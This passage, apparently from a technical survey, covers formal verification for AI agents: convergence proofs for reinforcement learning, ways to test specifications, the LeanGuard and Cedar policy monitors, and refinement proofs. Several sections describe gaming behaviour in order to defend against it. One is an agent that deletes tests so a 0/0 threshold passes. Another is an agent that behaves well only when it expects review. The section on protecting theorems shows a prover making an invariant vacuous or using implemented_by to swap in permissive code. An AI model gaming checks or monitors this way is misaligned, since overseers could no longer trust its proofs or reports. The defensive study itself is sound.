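For a fixed action, the rewards cancel, leaving γ times an average of differences, which is at most γ times the largest difference. Choosing the best action doesn't increase the distance either. Banach's fixed-point theorem then implies that exactly one V* satisfies BV* = V*, and that the guesses converge to it from any starting point. After n rounds, the error is at most γⁿ times the initial error. This bound guarantees a 100-fold reduction within 44 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 459 for γ = 0.99, so the higher discount factor that favours the honest fix also makes the guaranteed convergence slower.

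Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020), in *CertRL*, proved in Coq that value iteration converges to the optimum, and so does policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. To prove a property of the optimal value function V*, they show that the property holds for some initial guess, that the Bellman operator B preserves it, and that it survives taking limits. This extends the method used for invariants to a limit. Being less than 1 is a property that fails the last condition, since 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on are all less than 1 but their limit is 1. The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, known probabilities and a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. Their example is a turtle on a five-by-five grid that moves in the wrong direction a quarter of the time.

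Work in Isabelle covers similar ground. Chevallier formalised both algorithms, and so did *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022). Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2024), in *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration*, went further and produced a program that runs. It handles problems whose states consist of many variables, such as a ring of computers that are each working or broken, without listing every combination. The program approximates the values by a weighted sum of simple functions. If the weights converge, it reports an error err, and the theorem is

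```
(1 − γ)·‖V* − V‖  ≤  2γ·err
```

where V is the program's estimate. With γ = 0.99, an err of 0.01 allows the estimate to be wrong by 1.98. For the repair agent, whose best possible return is 1, that bound would be useless. While doing the proof, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz found that the original paper on the algorithm had left a term out of a definition, apparently by oversight.

All these algorithms know the probabilities in advance. Q-learning doesn't. It stores an estimate q(s, a) for each state and action, and after a step from s to s′ with reward r it makes the update

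```
q(s, a)  ←  q(s, a) + α_t·( r + γ·max over b of q(s′, b) − q(s, a) )
```

Zhang proved in Lean that with probability 1 these estimates converge to the optimal values. His assumptions are:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- A fixed policy chooses the actions during training, and under it every state-action pair can eventually lead to every other, without a fixed rhythm.
- The step size is α_t = 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1.

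The third assumption is partly an artefact of the proof method. Zhang also proved convergence for linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates a given policy's values as a weighted sum of features.

Chevallier formalised Dvoretzky's theorem, a general result about stochastic approximation, and thought a convergence proof for Q-learning was close. Zhang disagrees because a proof for the usual form of the algorithm must also show that the step sizes for each state-action pair sum to infinity, which he considers far from trivial to formalise.

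Proofs in this field benefit from mechanical checking. Zhang cites a peer-reviewed paper in which a major result was entirely wrong, according to its erratum, and a textbook whose second edition fixed a major gap in the first. But small steps can take a lot of code to formalize. One formula for a conditional expectation, which a person would write without comment, took about 1,000 lines of Lean, a tenth of the project.

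### Why none of this covers a large trained network

Zhang's theorem applies to the repair agent only if the agent's files have a maximum size and training starts a new session whenever one ends, so that the agent can return to earlier states. Both conditions are reasonable, but a 1,000-byte file has about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible contents, and Q-learning needs a separate estimate for each. The theorem also describes only what happens in the limit, and doesn't give a number of steps after which the estimates are good.

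The theorems don't cover language models, which compute their choices from billions of weights rather than from a table. A language model's output also isn't a weighted sum of fixed features, so the result about linear learning doesn't apply. Developers commonly train these models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the weights directly towards behaviour with a higher return. The training data comes from the model's own changing policy, whereas Zhang's proof requires a fixed policy. He expects that covering these methods will require major changes to his framework.

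*TorchLean* (2026) combines neural networks and reinforcement learning in one Lean library. Its definitions allow infinitely many states, and it includes the contraction property of the policy evaluation operator. Users can also prove properties of a policy network or check a recorded run against a contract, but the proofs don't cover the simulator that produces the runs. The library also doesn't include a theorem that training a large network finds the best policy.

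Even such a theorem would not settle the fourth claim, because the best policy in training may behave badly outside it. For example, an agent that always had a reviewer at step 12 during training may have learned to leave the tests alone only when it expects a review.

For small problems, one can check the trained policy directly instead of proving convergence. Hahn and colleagues did this with a model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities from a complete description of the environment. They trained on 21 environment models, the largest with 122 states, and the checker confirmed the success probabilities that the learner had found.

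## Checking that a specification says what was meant

A specification can be too weak, so that a program with unwanted behaviour satisfies it, or too strong, so that it rules out behaviour people want. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a sorting program as an example. A newcomer might specify only that the output is in ascending order, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. The specification must also require the output to contain each number as many times as the input does. If the author instead requires the output to equal the input, no program can satisfy the specification for an unsorted list.

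A specification that is too strong usually makes the proof fail, so somebody investigates, though they may first spend a long time looking for a mistake in the code. One that is too weak makes the proof easier, so the mistake can go unnoticed. In January 2022, Notional Finance found that a verified smart contract already in use allowed the same money to be spent twice. Part of its specification was vacuous, or trivially true, so faulty code could pass the proof.

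### Small theorems and examples

The easiest check is to prove small theorems that should follow from the definitions. Freer and Subramanian recommend these "sanity-check lemmas". Trying to prove one about a list with a single allow would have revealed the mistake in their own authorization function.

They also warn about functions that the Lean library defines everywhere by returning a default value, usually 0, where the mathematics has no answer. Division by zero is one of these. Suppose the company accepts a repair if at most 5 per cent of the tests fail:

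```
failed / total ≤ 0.05
```

If the agent deletes every test, the condition holds because Lean evaluates 0/0 as 0. An author who tries to prove that an empty test suite is unacceptable will discover this. Small theorems like this catch definitions that give absurd results in simple cases, but only in cases that somebody thinks to state.

An author can also check a specification against examples of actions it should allow and deny. The repair agent's policy, for instance, must allow a write to /work/src/date.py and deny a write to /work/tests/test_date.py. Both kinds of example are needed because the first exposes a policy that is too strict and the second exposes one that is too permissive. Examples would reveal the problem with symbolic links only if the author thought to include one that uses a link.

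Goldweber and colleagues turn examples into "spec-testing proofs", which need no finished program. To test the sorting specification, the tester tries to prove that the specification rejects the output [1, 42, 100] for the input [1, 6, 7, 2]. If the proof fails, either the specification is wrong or the verifier needs more help. The tester then tries to prove that the specification accepts this output, and a successful proof confirms the bug.

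IronSpec also automatically flags a specification that doesn't constrain a method's output in terms of its input. This catches the newcomer's sorting specification without any examples. The check looks for missing constraints, so it can overlook one that is present but wrong.

### Searching for counterexamples

A solver or a random generator can try inputs that nobody listed. For example, the Cedar query about writes under /work/tests covers every directory tree. However, somebody has to choose the question, and an administrator who never asks about new connections won't get a counterexample about them.

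Random testing works even when a solver cannot decide the question, but it can miss rare cases. According to Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, random testing flagged about 10 per cent of the published, human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks as too weak. These benchmarks measure how well models write verified programs, so a model can get credit for a program that satisfies a weak specification but does the wrong thing.

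### Mutating the specification

Programmers have long tested their test suites by mutation: they put a small error into a program and see whether any test fails. Goldweber and colleagues instead start with a program that has a complete proof, change the specification, and run the proof again. Suppose the repair agent's specification is S below, and a tool deletes one condition to get S′:

```
S    for every path q in /work/tests that has a file at the start,  F(q) = F₀(q)
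S′   for every path q in /work/tests,                               F(q) = F₀(q)
```

S′ is stronger because it also forbids new files. The framework refuses all writes in /work/tests, so the proof still succeeds, and IronSpec reports the mutation as "alive". The author learns that S allows the agent to add files there. In a Python project, a new file named conftest.py can change how the existing tests run. A later version of the framework could permit this and still satisfy S.

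IronSpec discards mutations that are equivalent to the original or weaker, since the old proof would also establish those. For a condition on a method's inputs, it discards mutations that are equivalent or stronger. This filtering is the main reason to mutate specifications instead of programs, because a tool can often compare the logical strength of two formulas but not of two pieces of code.

An alive mutation may be a false alarm, since authors often deliberately leave a specification weaker than the program. IronSpec can also miss a flaw in the specification. If the framework allowed new files too, the proof of S′ would fail, and IronSpec would report nothing.

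Goldweber and colleagues tested 14 specifications: six of their own, two with bugs planted for an earlier study, and six from real verified systems. The real systems included a file server, an AWS encryption library and software for the Ethereum blockchain. The researchers found ten specification bugs, with at least one in each real system, even though all six systems had already passed their proofs. Six systems are too few to estimate how common such bugs are.

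### Independent review

Until recently, most projects checked their specifications only by reading them. Defenders of this method argue that specifications are short enough to inspect. A study by Fonseca and others, cited by Goldweber and colleagues, found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems built by experts. Two of the bugs were in the specifications, and finding these took close manual examination by people who understood the systems.

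Freer and Subramanian advise reviewing the definitions and statements separately from the proofs, and having someone other than the author read them before anyone starts a proof. A reader can notice that the model has no symbolic links, which no mutation of S would reveal. But a reader who shares the author's assumptions can miss what the author missed.

For a Cedar policy, the administrator could ask a colleague to write a second version from the English rules, without seeing the first. Cedar's equivalence analysis then returns a request that one version allows and the other denies, if there is one. This finds ambiguities in the English, but not a misreading that both people share.

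### The PocketFlow experiment

Moon and Varshney had language models write the specification, the model of the code and the proof for PocketFlow, so they needed automatic checks. Their pipeline has seven phases. In the first two, it explores the code and writes an interface contract, which describes the types of data each part of a workflow accepts and returns. It then generates a specification, validates it and runs Dafny. If something fails, it classifies the failure and repairs the proof. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 did most of the writing and reasoning.

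A model that can see the code may simply describe what the code does and call that the specification. To prevent this, the step that derives the safety property receives only the interface contract and a fixed template of properties. A later step sees the code as well, but it can't change the property. Moon and Varshney call this an information barrier and express it as

```
MI(P; I | R, θ) = 0
```

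Here MI is mutual information, P is the property, I is the implementation, R is the contract and template, and θ is the model's weights. Once R and θ are known, P gives no further information about I. The equation is correct but weaker than it looks, because a model that had seen the code wrote the contract, and the weights may also contain information about the code, since PocketFlow is public.

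Each specification then has to pass three gates:

| Gate | What the pipeline does | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Parses and type-checks the Dafny files | This succeeds within 30 seconds |
| Vacuity | Reduces the invariant to a basic well-formedness condition and empties the lemmas' proofs | Verification fails |
| Discrimination | Has a language model put a plausible modelling error into the proof file | Verification fails |

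The second gate catches specifications so weak that they need no real proof, and the third catches those that a faulty model would satisfy. Both gates change only the proof file and leave the main theorem unchanged.

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline on two workflows, each with and without the barrier. The first workflow reads files, which the template's fields describe directly. The barrier made little difference there. Without it, the specification gained an extra condition about the history, a more specific starting state and some comments quoting the source code, but it still constrained the program.

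The second workflow looks up documents to answer questions. It records each document it reads in the list `docs_read`, and it may read only documents in `allowed_docs`. The template has neither field. Its closest equivalents are `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools`, and its safety condition requires every recorded call to use an allowed tool.

With the barrier, the model treated reading a document as a tool call, so the condition meant that the workflow reads only allowed documents, although the names were misleading. Without the barrier, the model correctly did not treat document reads as tool calls, and it left `tool_calls` unchanged at every step. The list was therefore always empty. This made the safety predicate, a condition on every entry in the list, vacuously true, and nothing in the specification restricted which documents the agent could read.

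Dafny verified both versions, and both passed all three gates. The gates test the part of the proof about the framework's general bookkeeping, such as the step count and the length of the history. Damaging that part makes verification fail, as the gates require, even if the rule about tools constrains nothing. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each safety condition applies to something in at least one reachable state, but they have not built this check.

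In this case, the model with more information wrote the worse specification. One pair of runs per workflow is too few to show how often this would happen. A human reviewer might have caught the error, because the generated file contained the comment "no tool-allowlist gate in this flow". Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and runs without the barrier used 25 to 56 per cent more than runs with it.

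### The same error in one line

The repair agent may connect only to packages.example. Suppose a model of its framework records connections in `downloads`, but the author of the specification expects them in `fetched`:

```
structure State where
  fetched   : List String := []
  downloads : List String := []

def step (s : State) : Action → State
  | .fetch h => { s with downloads := h :: s.downloads }
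  | _        => s

def run (s : State) (acts : List Action) : State := acts.foldl step s

theorem only_packages (acts : List Action) :
    ∀ h ∈ (run {} acts).fetched, h = "packages.example"
```

The theorem is easy to prove by induction because no action adds anything to `fetched`. But `step` doesn't check the host, so the agent can connect to attacker.example.

A reachability check runs a session in which the list should not be empty:

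```
#eval (run {} [.fetch "packages.example"]).fetched
```

Lean prints `[]`, but the author expected one host. Once the author replaces `fetched` with `downloads` in the theorem, the proof fails, and a fetch from attacker.example is a counterexample.

Mutating the code would also expose the error. If `step` did check the host, deleting that check should make the theorem false, but the version about `fetched` would remain true. The PocketFlow gates did not change the specification's own steps, so they could not detect this error.

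A reachability check shows that a condition applies to something, but not that it applies to everything it should. If the agent can also connect through a shell command that `downloads` doesn't record, the check still succeeds even though the specification misses those connections.

### From English policy to logic

Most organisations already have their rules in English, so somebody has to translate them into a formal specification. If the translation leaves out a rule, the proof assistant's kernel will still accept a correct proof about the wrong policy.

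Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, built a monitor that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy written in Lean. Rules can refer to earlier events, for example to require that the agent looked up an order before changing it. A call goes ahead under these conditions:

```
allow  ⇔  at least one permit holds
          ∧  every requirement that applies holds
          ∧  no forbid that applies holds
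          ∧  no rule causes an error
```

When a rule causes an error, LeanGuard denies the call, whereas Cedar ignores the rule. Missing data therefore cannot disable a prohibition in LeanGuard. The LeanGuard team also defined the meaning of policies separately in temporal logic and proved that the results of the program that evaluates them always match that definition.

The translation from English policies to Lean rules has no such proof. A language model drafted the rules from the policies of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company, and people corrected the drafts by hand. The final 45 rules take up 583 lines of Lean and cover only the parts of the policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. Sankar and colleagues don't report how many drafted rules were wrong, so the experiment gives no accuracy figure for the translation.

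Five Qwen models each attempted 278 tasks. Without the monitor, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids; with it, they carried out none, because the monitor refuses such calls. Task success fell from 72.7 to 68.9 per cent when the monitor only refused a call, and to 70.9 per cent when it also explained which rule the call broke. The drop to 70.9 per cent could be due to chance.

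The closest thing to a measure of translation errors comes from a language model that read the sessions and judged them against the English policy. Across the two versions of the monitor, this judge objected to 182 calls that LeanGuard had allowed:

| What the objection was about | Calls |
|---|---|
| Consent, where LeanGuard had a recorded confirmation | 71 |
| Facts that LeanGuard had but the judge did not see | 37 |
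| Transfers to a human agent, with no Lean rule | 23 |
| The order of the customer's requests, with no Lean rule | 23 |
| Consent for an action that needs none under the Lean policy | 18 |
| Other behaviour with no Lean rule | 5 |
| Calls that only read data | 5 |

The English policy covers transfers to a human agent and the Lean policy doesn't, so this is a real gap. The order of requests is not a gap, because the English policy doesn't regulate it. The 71 objections about recorded consent may involve a third kind of error, which is incorrect evidence. Another language model simulated the screen on which customers confirm an action, and it sometimes recorded an approval incorrectly, for example by dropping the customer's payment limit. The monitor can then rely on a false record even when the translation and the proof are both correct.

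The judge looked only at calls that went ahead, so it could not find rules that are too strict. Two of the Lean rules are stricter than the English policy, and they alone accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped. Strictness had a larger effect on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, where the team let the agents read but not write. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. About half the harmless tasks lost were medical ones in which the policy blocked the agent from registering the patient. The correctness theorem holds for this policy too, but one example of a call that must be allowed would have exposed the problem.

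LeanGuard's repair feature also depends on a separate condition that defines which changes to a denied call preserve what the user wanted. Lean searches for a small change to the call and proves that the policy allows the result. The proof is relative to the condition, so somebody has to check that condition like any other specification. On recorded sessions, Lean found such a change for 88 of the 252 denials caused by wrong argument values, such as a refund to the wrong payment method.

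### Counting wrong annotations

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured translation errors. Its system checks workflows, which are plans that divide an agent's task into steps with English instructions. A language model annotates each step with conditions that must hold before it and those that should hold after it. Lean then checks that the earlier steps provide everything each step needs. For example, the system found a plan whose verification step relied on evidence from an earlier conversation that was not available to that step.

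The check assumes that a model can complete any step whose starting conditions hold. This is the opposite of the havoc assumption, so a workflow that passes is consistent as specified but not necessarily safe. Passing still seems useful. On average across five models, three workflows that passed solved 58.3 per cent of 50 hard programming tasks, and three that failed solved 43.5 per cent. The sample of workflows is small, but a more direct test supports the result. Giving the steps of one failing workflow access to the earlier conversation made it pass and raised its success rate with GPT-5.2 from 52 to 62 per cent.

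To measure the translation's accuracy, Wang and colleagues manually checked all 1,460 annotations in 12 workflows and found 36 wrong, or 2.47 per cent. Correcting them didn't change whether any workflow passed. This is encouraging, but with only 12 workflows, the true rate of such changes could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The workflows also averaged three wrong annotations each, so a low error rate per annotation doesn't mean that whole specifications are usually correct.

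All 36 errors made conditions too permissive or too weak. Such errors are easy to miss because a missing requirement goes unnoticed, while an overly strict condition tends to make the check fail. Lean could not have found these errors, because it is used only after the annotations are written.

AutoCedar's errors were also in translation. It met every formal target it was given but sometimes derived the wrong target from English. Running the specification is one way to measure such errors without a reference policy. *Verus-SpecGym* compiles specifications written for the verifier Verus into executable checks and tries them on hidden tests. The score depends on how well the tests capture what people wanted.

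### Intention has no formal form

One objection to all these procedures is that a program cannot compare the specification with what the author meant, because that exists only in the author's head or in English. A sanity lemma, a list of examples or a second translation is another text that can also be wrong.

*Testing Specifications In Dafny* (2024), an early presentation of IronSpec, accepts that nobody can prove a specification correct and proposes testing as a compromise. Testing works because when two descriptions of the same intention disagree, at least one of them is wrong. For example, a person can see that a specification is wrong if it accepts an empty list as the sorted form of [1, 6, 7, 2], even without a formal version of the intention. The ten bugs in verified systems are good evidence that testing finds real mistakes.

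Agreement between a policy and a set of examples is weaker evidence that the policy says what was meant when both have a common source. If one language model writes both from the same English sentence, both may contain the same misinterpretation. Even when they have independent authors, agreement can't be used to estimate how many errors remain.

The objection also assumes that the author started with a complete intention. An administrator who wrote "not the tests" may never have considered whether the agent should be allowed to add a file such as conftest.py. When a mutation raises the question, the administrator has to decide, and can then record the decision in the specification.

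## Writing the proofs and connecting them to running code

Once the specification captures what the administrator meant, somebody has to prove that the repair agent's rules satisfy it, then show that the program enforcing the rules behaves like the model in the proof. The difficulty of the proof depends largely on how its author sets up the definitions.

### Rules as data or as functions

The Lean definition of the small policy language stores each condition as a function, `c : Action → Bool`. This is quick to write because the author can use any Lean function of that type as a condition, and Lean can already evaluate it. However, other code can only run the function on an action. It can't list the directories the condition mentions, print the condition for an auditor or translate it into a formula for a solver.

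The alternative is to represent conditions as data and write an evaluator for them:

```
inductive Cond where
  | isWrite
  | inside (dir : String)
  | and (c d : Cond)
  | not (c : Cond)

def holds : Cond → Action → Bool
  | .isWrite,    a => a.isWrite
  | .inside dir, a => a.inside dir
  | .and c d,    a => holds c a && holds d a
  | .not c,      a => !holds c a
```

A function can now walk through a condition and list its directories, and a proof about all conditions has one case for each of the four constructors. Programming-language researchers call this a deep embedding, and they call the version with functions a shallow embedding. The deep version takes more work and limits authors to conditions the syntax can express. That limit is useful if a solver has to decide questions about the conditions.

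An administrator who wants to prove one theorem about one policy can write the policy as a function, but an analyser such as SymCert needs the policy as data because it translates the policy's text. Cedar's Lean models therefore represent policies as syntax trees, which caused an unexpected problem. A Cedar value can be a set of other values, and Lean rejects that definition if it uses Lean's standard sets, because they carry conditions that make the definition circular. Disselkoen and colleagues wrote their own sets and maps instead, with 244 lines of definitions and 681 lines of proofs.

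### Relations and evaluators

The four rules for `p, a ⇓ d` define a relation between policies, actions and decisions, whereas `eval` computes the decision. The relation looks like this in Lean:

```
inductive Eval : Policy → Action → Bool → Prop where
  | allow : Eval .allow a true
  | deny  : Eval .deny a false
  | yes {c : Action → Bool} :
      c a = true  → Eval p a d → Eval (.cond c p q) a d
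  | no {c : Action → Bool} :
      c a = false → Eval q a d → Eval (.cond c p q) a d
```

This definition does not guarantee that a policy gives a decision for every action, or that it gives only one, so the author has to prove both. With `eval` both are automatic, since Lean accepts an ordinary recursive function only if it always finishes. An engineer can also run `eval` on examples. Disselkoen and colleagues wrote all of Cedar's models as functions for this reason, and while proving that the functions terminate, they discovered that the validator could run forever.

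A relation is the better choice when there is no single answer or when a program may never stop. A program in a sandbox may loop, and an unconstrained model may return any action, so Moon and Varshney describe the framework by a step relation. For a policy language, an author can have both definitions and prove that they agree:

```
theorem eval_iff (p : Policy) (a : Action) (d : Bool) :
    Eval p a d ↔ eval p a = d
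```

The proof of the left-to-right direction is an induction on the rules used to derive the decision, and the proof of the converse is an induction on the policy.

### Programs that call outside services

An agent's framework asks a model for an action, waits for the reply, performs the action and asks again, possibly forever. Interaction trees represent such a program as a tree, which may be infinite, with three kinds of node:

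```
Ret(v)      finish with the result v
Tau(t)      take one internal step, then continue as t
Vis(e, k)   perform the event e, then continue as k(x), where x is the reply
```

A proof about the tree has to cover every possible reply, because k gives a continuation for each one. If e is a request to a language model, this is equivalent to modeling the request as a havoc statement, which assigns an arbitrary value to the reply.

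McCann (2026), in *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, uses interaction trees in Rocq to model Mashin, his company's system for AI workflows. A program in this formal model can only issue directives, such as a call to an AI model or a web request. A wrapper turns each directive into four checks, the effect itself, and three recording steps. If a check fails, the wrapper loops forever without performing the effect.

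The main theorem states that every program run through the wrapper satisfies a predicate named `gov_safe`. The 213-line proof uses coinduction because ordinary induction doesn't work on infinite trees. It shows that each step is allowed and leads to a tree for which the same claim holds.

The predicate keeps a flag that starts as false. A check sets it to true, and an effect is allowed only while it is true. McCann also proves that an effect with no check before it violates the predicate, so the predicate isn't vacuous.

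It is still weaker than it sounds. As printed, even a failed check sets the flag to true, and nothing resets it. A program could fail one check, send any number of requests, and still satisfy `gov_safe`. The wrapper doesn't do this, but the theorem would still hold if it did. Trying to prove that an effect after a failed check violates the predicate would have exposed the problem. McCann separately proves that a refused directive causes no effect, in a model of how the runtime handles one directive at a time.

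### Proofs for any set of labels

Sistla and colleagues make the set of labels a parameter in their general proofs about Tether, so that adding a label doesn't mean redoing them, as it may for a proof about only Public and Secret. The proofs use only the laws that every lattice obeys. The theorems therefore also hold for pairs of labels, and an administrator could add a component recording which customer the data belongs to without changing these proofs. The invariants about secrets are less general because they name particular labels and a particular policy.

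### Dividing a large proof

SymCert shows how much proof structure matters at a larger scale. Its central theorem relates Cedar's evaluator to the formulas that SymCert produces. A direct proof must handle the evaluator, the translation and the meaning of the formula in every case. Torlak first tried this in Dafny. The proof took about 8,000 lines to cover only part of Cedar, broke easily and contained no lemmas that the other components could reuse.

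The Lean version splits the theorem into two simpler properties. Ê is a symbolic input, in which some values are unknown. A solution I assigns values to the unknowns, and X[I] is X with those values filled in. As before, ε is an ordinary Cedar input, and ~ means two things represent the same value.

```
Interpretability   compile(e, Ê)[I]  =  compile(e, Ê[I])

Reducibility       if L has no unknowns and ε ~ L,
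                   then eval(e, ε) ~ compile(e, L)
```

Suppose e is the test `resource in Dir::"/work/tests"` and the ancestors of the file r are unknown. Compiling e gives the formula t ∈ A(r), where t is the directory `/work/tests` and A(r) is the set of r's ancestors. Filling in A(r) = {/work, /work/tests} makes the formula true. If the ancestors are filled in before compiling, the compiler simplifies the test to true. Interpretability means that both orders always give the same result. Reducibility means that when nothing is unknown, the compiler gives the same result as Cedar's evaluator.

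If ε ~ Ê[I], the central theorem follows in two steps:

```
compile(e, Ê)[I]  =  compile(e, Ê[I])     by interpretability
                  ~  eval(e, ε)           by reducibility
```

The Lean proof of this theorem is four lines long. The harder part is proving the two properties, which hold because SymCert builds every formula through small functions, one for each operator. The function for "not", for example, returns false when given true, and returns t when given "not t". Torlak proved the properties once for each function, and all the larger proofs reuse those lemmas. The proofs exposed subtle bugs that these simplifications had caused during development.

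The compiler and the shared lemmas took 408 hours. The authorizer, the hierarchy constraints and the extraction of counterexamples together took only 208 because they could reuse that work. The comparison with the Dafny attempt isn't controlled, because both the tool and the method changed, but a four-line proof of the main theorem is good evidence that the division was right.

### When a solver is enough

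An administrator with a question about one Cedar policy can use a solver instead of writing any of these proofs. A solver is enough if the question concerns one request or a fixed number of steps, and the formula is in a fragment the solver can decide. A solver can also prove the inductive step of the theorem about /work/tests, once a person has supplied the invariant.

A proof assistant is better for proving claims about every policy in a language or every lattice of labels, because these proofs need induction over something other than a list of actions. The two tools are often used together, as in SymCert.

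### Proofs by language models

Language models can now do much of the work in these projects. Yao tested models on 423 specifications, for each of which they had to write a Lean program and a proof that it meets the specification. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0 per cent when given up to 50 model calls per task, feedback from Lean and a search tool for Lean's mathematics library. When Yao divided the work among several agents, one design solved a wider range of medium-difficulty tasks with fewer tokens, but a single agent working without interruption did better on the hardest tasks.

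Those tasks are self-contained. Lwin, of Astrio Labs, instead used 100 theorems from 11 existing Lean projects, on subjects such as compilers, type systems and circuit libraries. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, compares coding agents working alone with the same agents inside a framework that adds search tools and a review of each proof:

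| Agent and model | Framework | Proved, benchmark rules | Proved, standard axioms only | Cost of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | No | 93 | 82 | $69 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | Yes | 100 | 88 | $62 |
| Claude Code, Opus 5, very high effort | No | 100 | 89 | $135 |
| Claude Code, Opus 5, very high effort | Yes | 100 | 96 | $111 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | Yes | 70 | 65 | $33 |

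The cheapest set-up that proved everything cost 62 cents per theorem. The framework also completed all 672 problems of PutnamBench, which come from a university mathematics competition, at an average of $4.72 each.

Lwin evaluated his own framework. The budgets for sampling and review also differed between set-ups, so one can't attribute the seven extra theorems with Codex to any particular feature. The last row uses the same model and effort as the second, so comparing them shows how much the surrounding software matters. An independent checker examined 69 of the 100 proofs in the second row and accepted 63, so the score depends partly on which check one counts.

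In each benchmark task, somebody had already written the definitions and chosen a theorem to prove. Torlak had to find a way to divide the problem that made the proofs manageable, and the benchmarks don't measure that. The benchmark prices therefore don't mean that a model could have produced SymCert for a few hundred dollars.

Larger projects still seem to need some human help. Lwin's framework used GPT-6 Astra to produce a proof about the logic underlying some proof assistants, in 233 files and about 28,600 lines. An operator gave strategic guidance and helped the system recover from failures, so Lwin reports no standard cost for the proof.

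### Protecting the theorem from the prover

A model can get a useless proof past the kernel by changing what the theorem means, even if the text of the theorem stays the same. Suppose a model has to prove that the repair agent never changes its tests, and submits this:

```
namespace Submission

def Inv (F : Files) : Prop := True

theorem safe (acts : List Action) : Inv (exec F₀ acts) := trivial

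end Submission
```

The theorem looks as the administrator wrote it, but inside the namespace, `Inv` now refers to a condition that is always true. Lwin gives a similar example from mathematics, in which a proof redefines "greatest element of a set" to mean only "element of the set" and so no longer has to show that the other elements are smaller.

Comparing the theorem's text therefore isn't enough. Lwin's framework also rejects new definitions that change what a name in the theorem refers to. The comparator tool avoids the problem by building the trusted statement and the submission separately and comparing the results.

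Checking which axioms a proof uses catches a different kind of cheating. Most Lean mathematics uses at most three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If `#print axioms` lists `sorryAx`, the proof has a gap somewhere, possibly in a lemma that the prover didn't write. The numbers in the table's column for standard axioms are lower partly because some of the existing projects contain lemmas with gaps. Others use a tactic such as `native_decide`, which proves a claim by compiling and running a program, so the user has to trust the compiler as well as the kernel.

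Two Lean annotations can make a compiled program run different code from the code a theorem describes. `@[implemented_by]` tells the compiler to substitute another Lean function, and `@[extern]` tells it to substitute a function written in another language, usually C. Both have legitimate uses, mainly speed. But a model could prove that `eval` protects the tests, then attach a replacement that permits everything, and the kernel would not check the replacement. Lwin's framework rejects submissions that contain either annotation.

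Finally, a second model session reviews each proof for problems such as weakened statements and vacuous definitions, without seeing the conversation that produced the proof. The framework accepts a proof only if the file on disk is the one that both the checker and the reviewer examined. On PutnamBench, the reviewer approved 662 of the 672 proofs in the first round. A model reviewer can make mistakes, so its review only supplements the other checks.

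### Compiling the model or running it directly

All these safeguards concern a theorem about a model. The most direct way to connect that theorem to a running system is to run the model itself. In Tether, Lean evaluates the same policy definition that the proofs are about, so there is no separate program that could differ from the model. The user still has to trust the part of Lean that runs the definition and the code that feeds it actions.

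The Cedar team considered a similar plan. They would have written a fast, full-featured version of the whole product in Lean, proved it equivalent to the simple model, and compiled it to C. Disselkoen and colleagues decided against this because few programmers know Lean and it lacks many libraries that mainstream languages have. An engineer investigating a failure might also have to step through generated C code. And because C doesn't prevent memory errors, a bug in Lean's compiler could create a security hole.

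Speed wasn't the obstacle, since the Lean authorizer took a median of 6 microseconds per input in the team's tests and the Rust version took 10. A later account by Lean gives 5 and 7. The comparison isn't quite equal because the Rust version also produces detailed diagnostics, but a Lean monitor would clearly be fast enough for an agent that takes seconds to choose an action.

### Proving that the program refines the model

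An engineer can also write the program in an ordinary language and prove that it refines the model. Suppose the model of the repair agent's gateway keeps a list h of every path the agent has read, and forbids a fetch if the key file is in h. To save memory, the program stores only one bit, b. The engineer relates their states by

```
b = true   exactly when   key ∈ h
```

At the start, b is false and h is empty, so the relation holds. When the agent reads a path q, the two change as follows:

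```
model      h  becomes  q :: h
program    b  becomes  (b or q = key)
```

The key is in q :: h exactly when q is the key or the key was already in h, so the relation still holds after the step. By induction it holds throughout the session, and the program forbids the same fetches as the model. If the programmer mistakenly writes `b := (q = key)`, the proof fails, because after the agent reads the key and then date.py, b is false although the key is in h. The program would then let the agent send the key out.

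For real programs, the relation also has to describe how data is laid out in memory and what happens when an operation fails. This is partly why seL4's first proof took so much work. Disselkoen and colleagues considered verifying Cedar's Rust code directly, but judged in 2024 that the available tools couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library and had trouble with large programs. More people have used the tools since then. Yao lists a project that verifies a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography with Verus, and another that translates Rust into Lean.

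### Cedar's differential testing

The Cedar team instead wrote the product in Rust and tests it against the Lean model. A generator produces millions of random policies, requests and entity stores, both versions process each one, and any difference in the result means that at least one version is wrong. Disselkoen and colleagues give these sizes, in lines of code:

| Component | Lean model | Lean proofs | Rust program |
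|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Sets and maps | 244 | 681 | – |
| Parser | – | – | 4,114 |

The Rust program is more than nine times as long as the model, or about seven times as long without the parser, which has no model. Lean checks all the proofs and compiles the models in about three minutes. According to the Lean project, AWS releases a new version of Cedar only when the model, proofs and tests are up to date.

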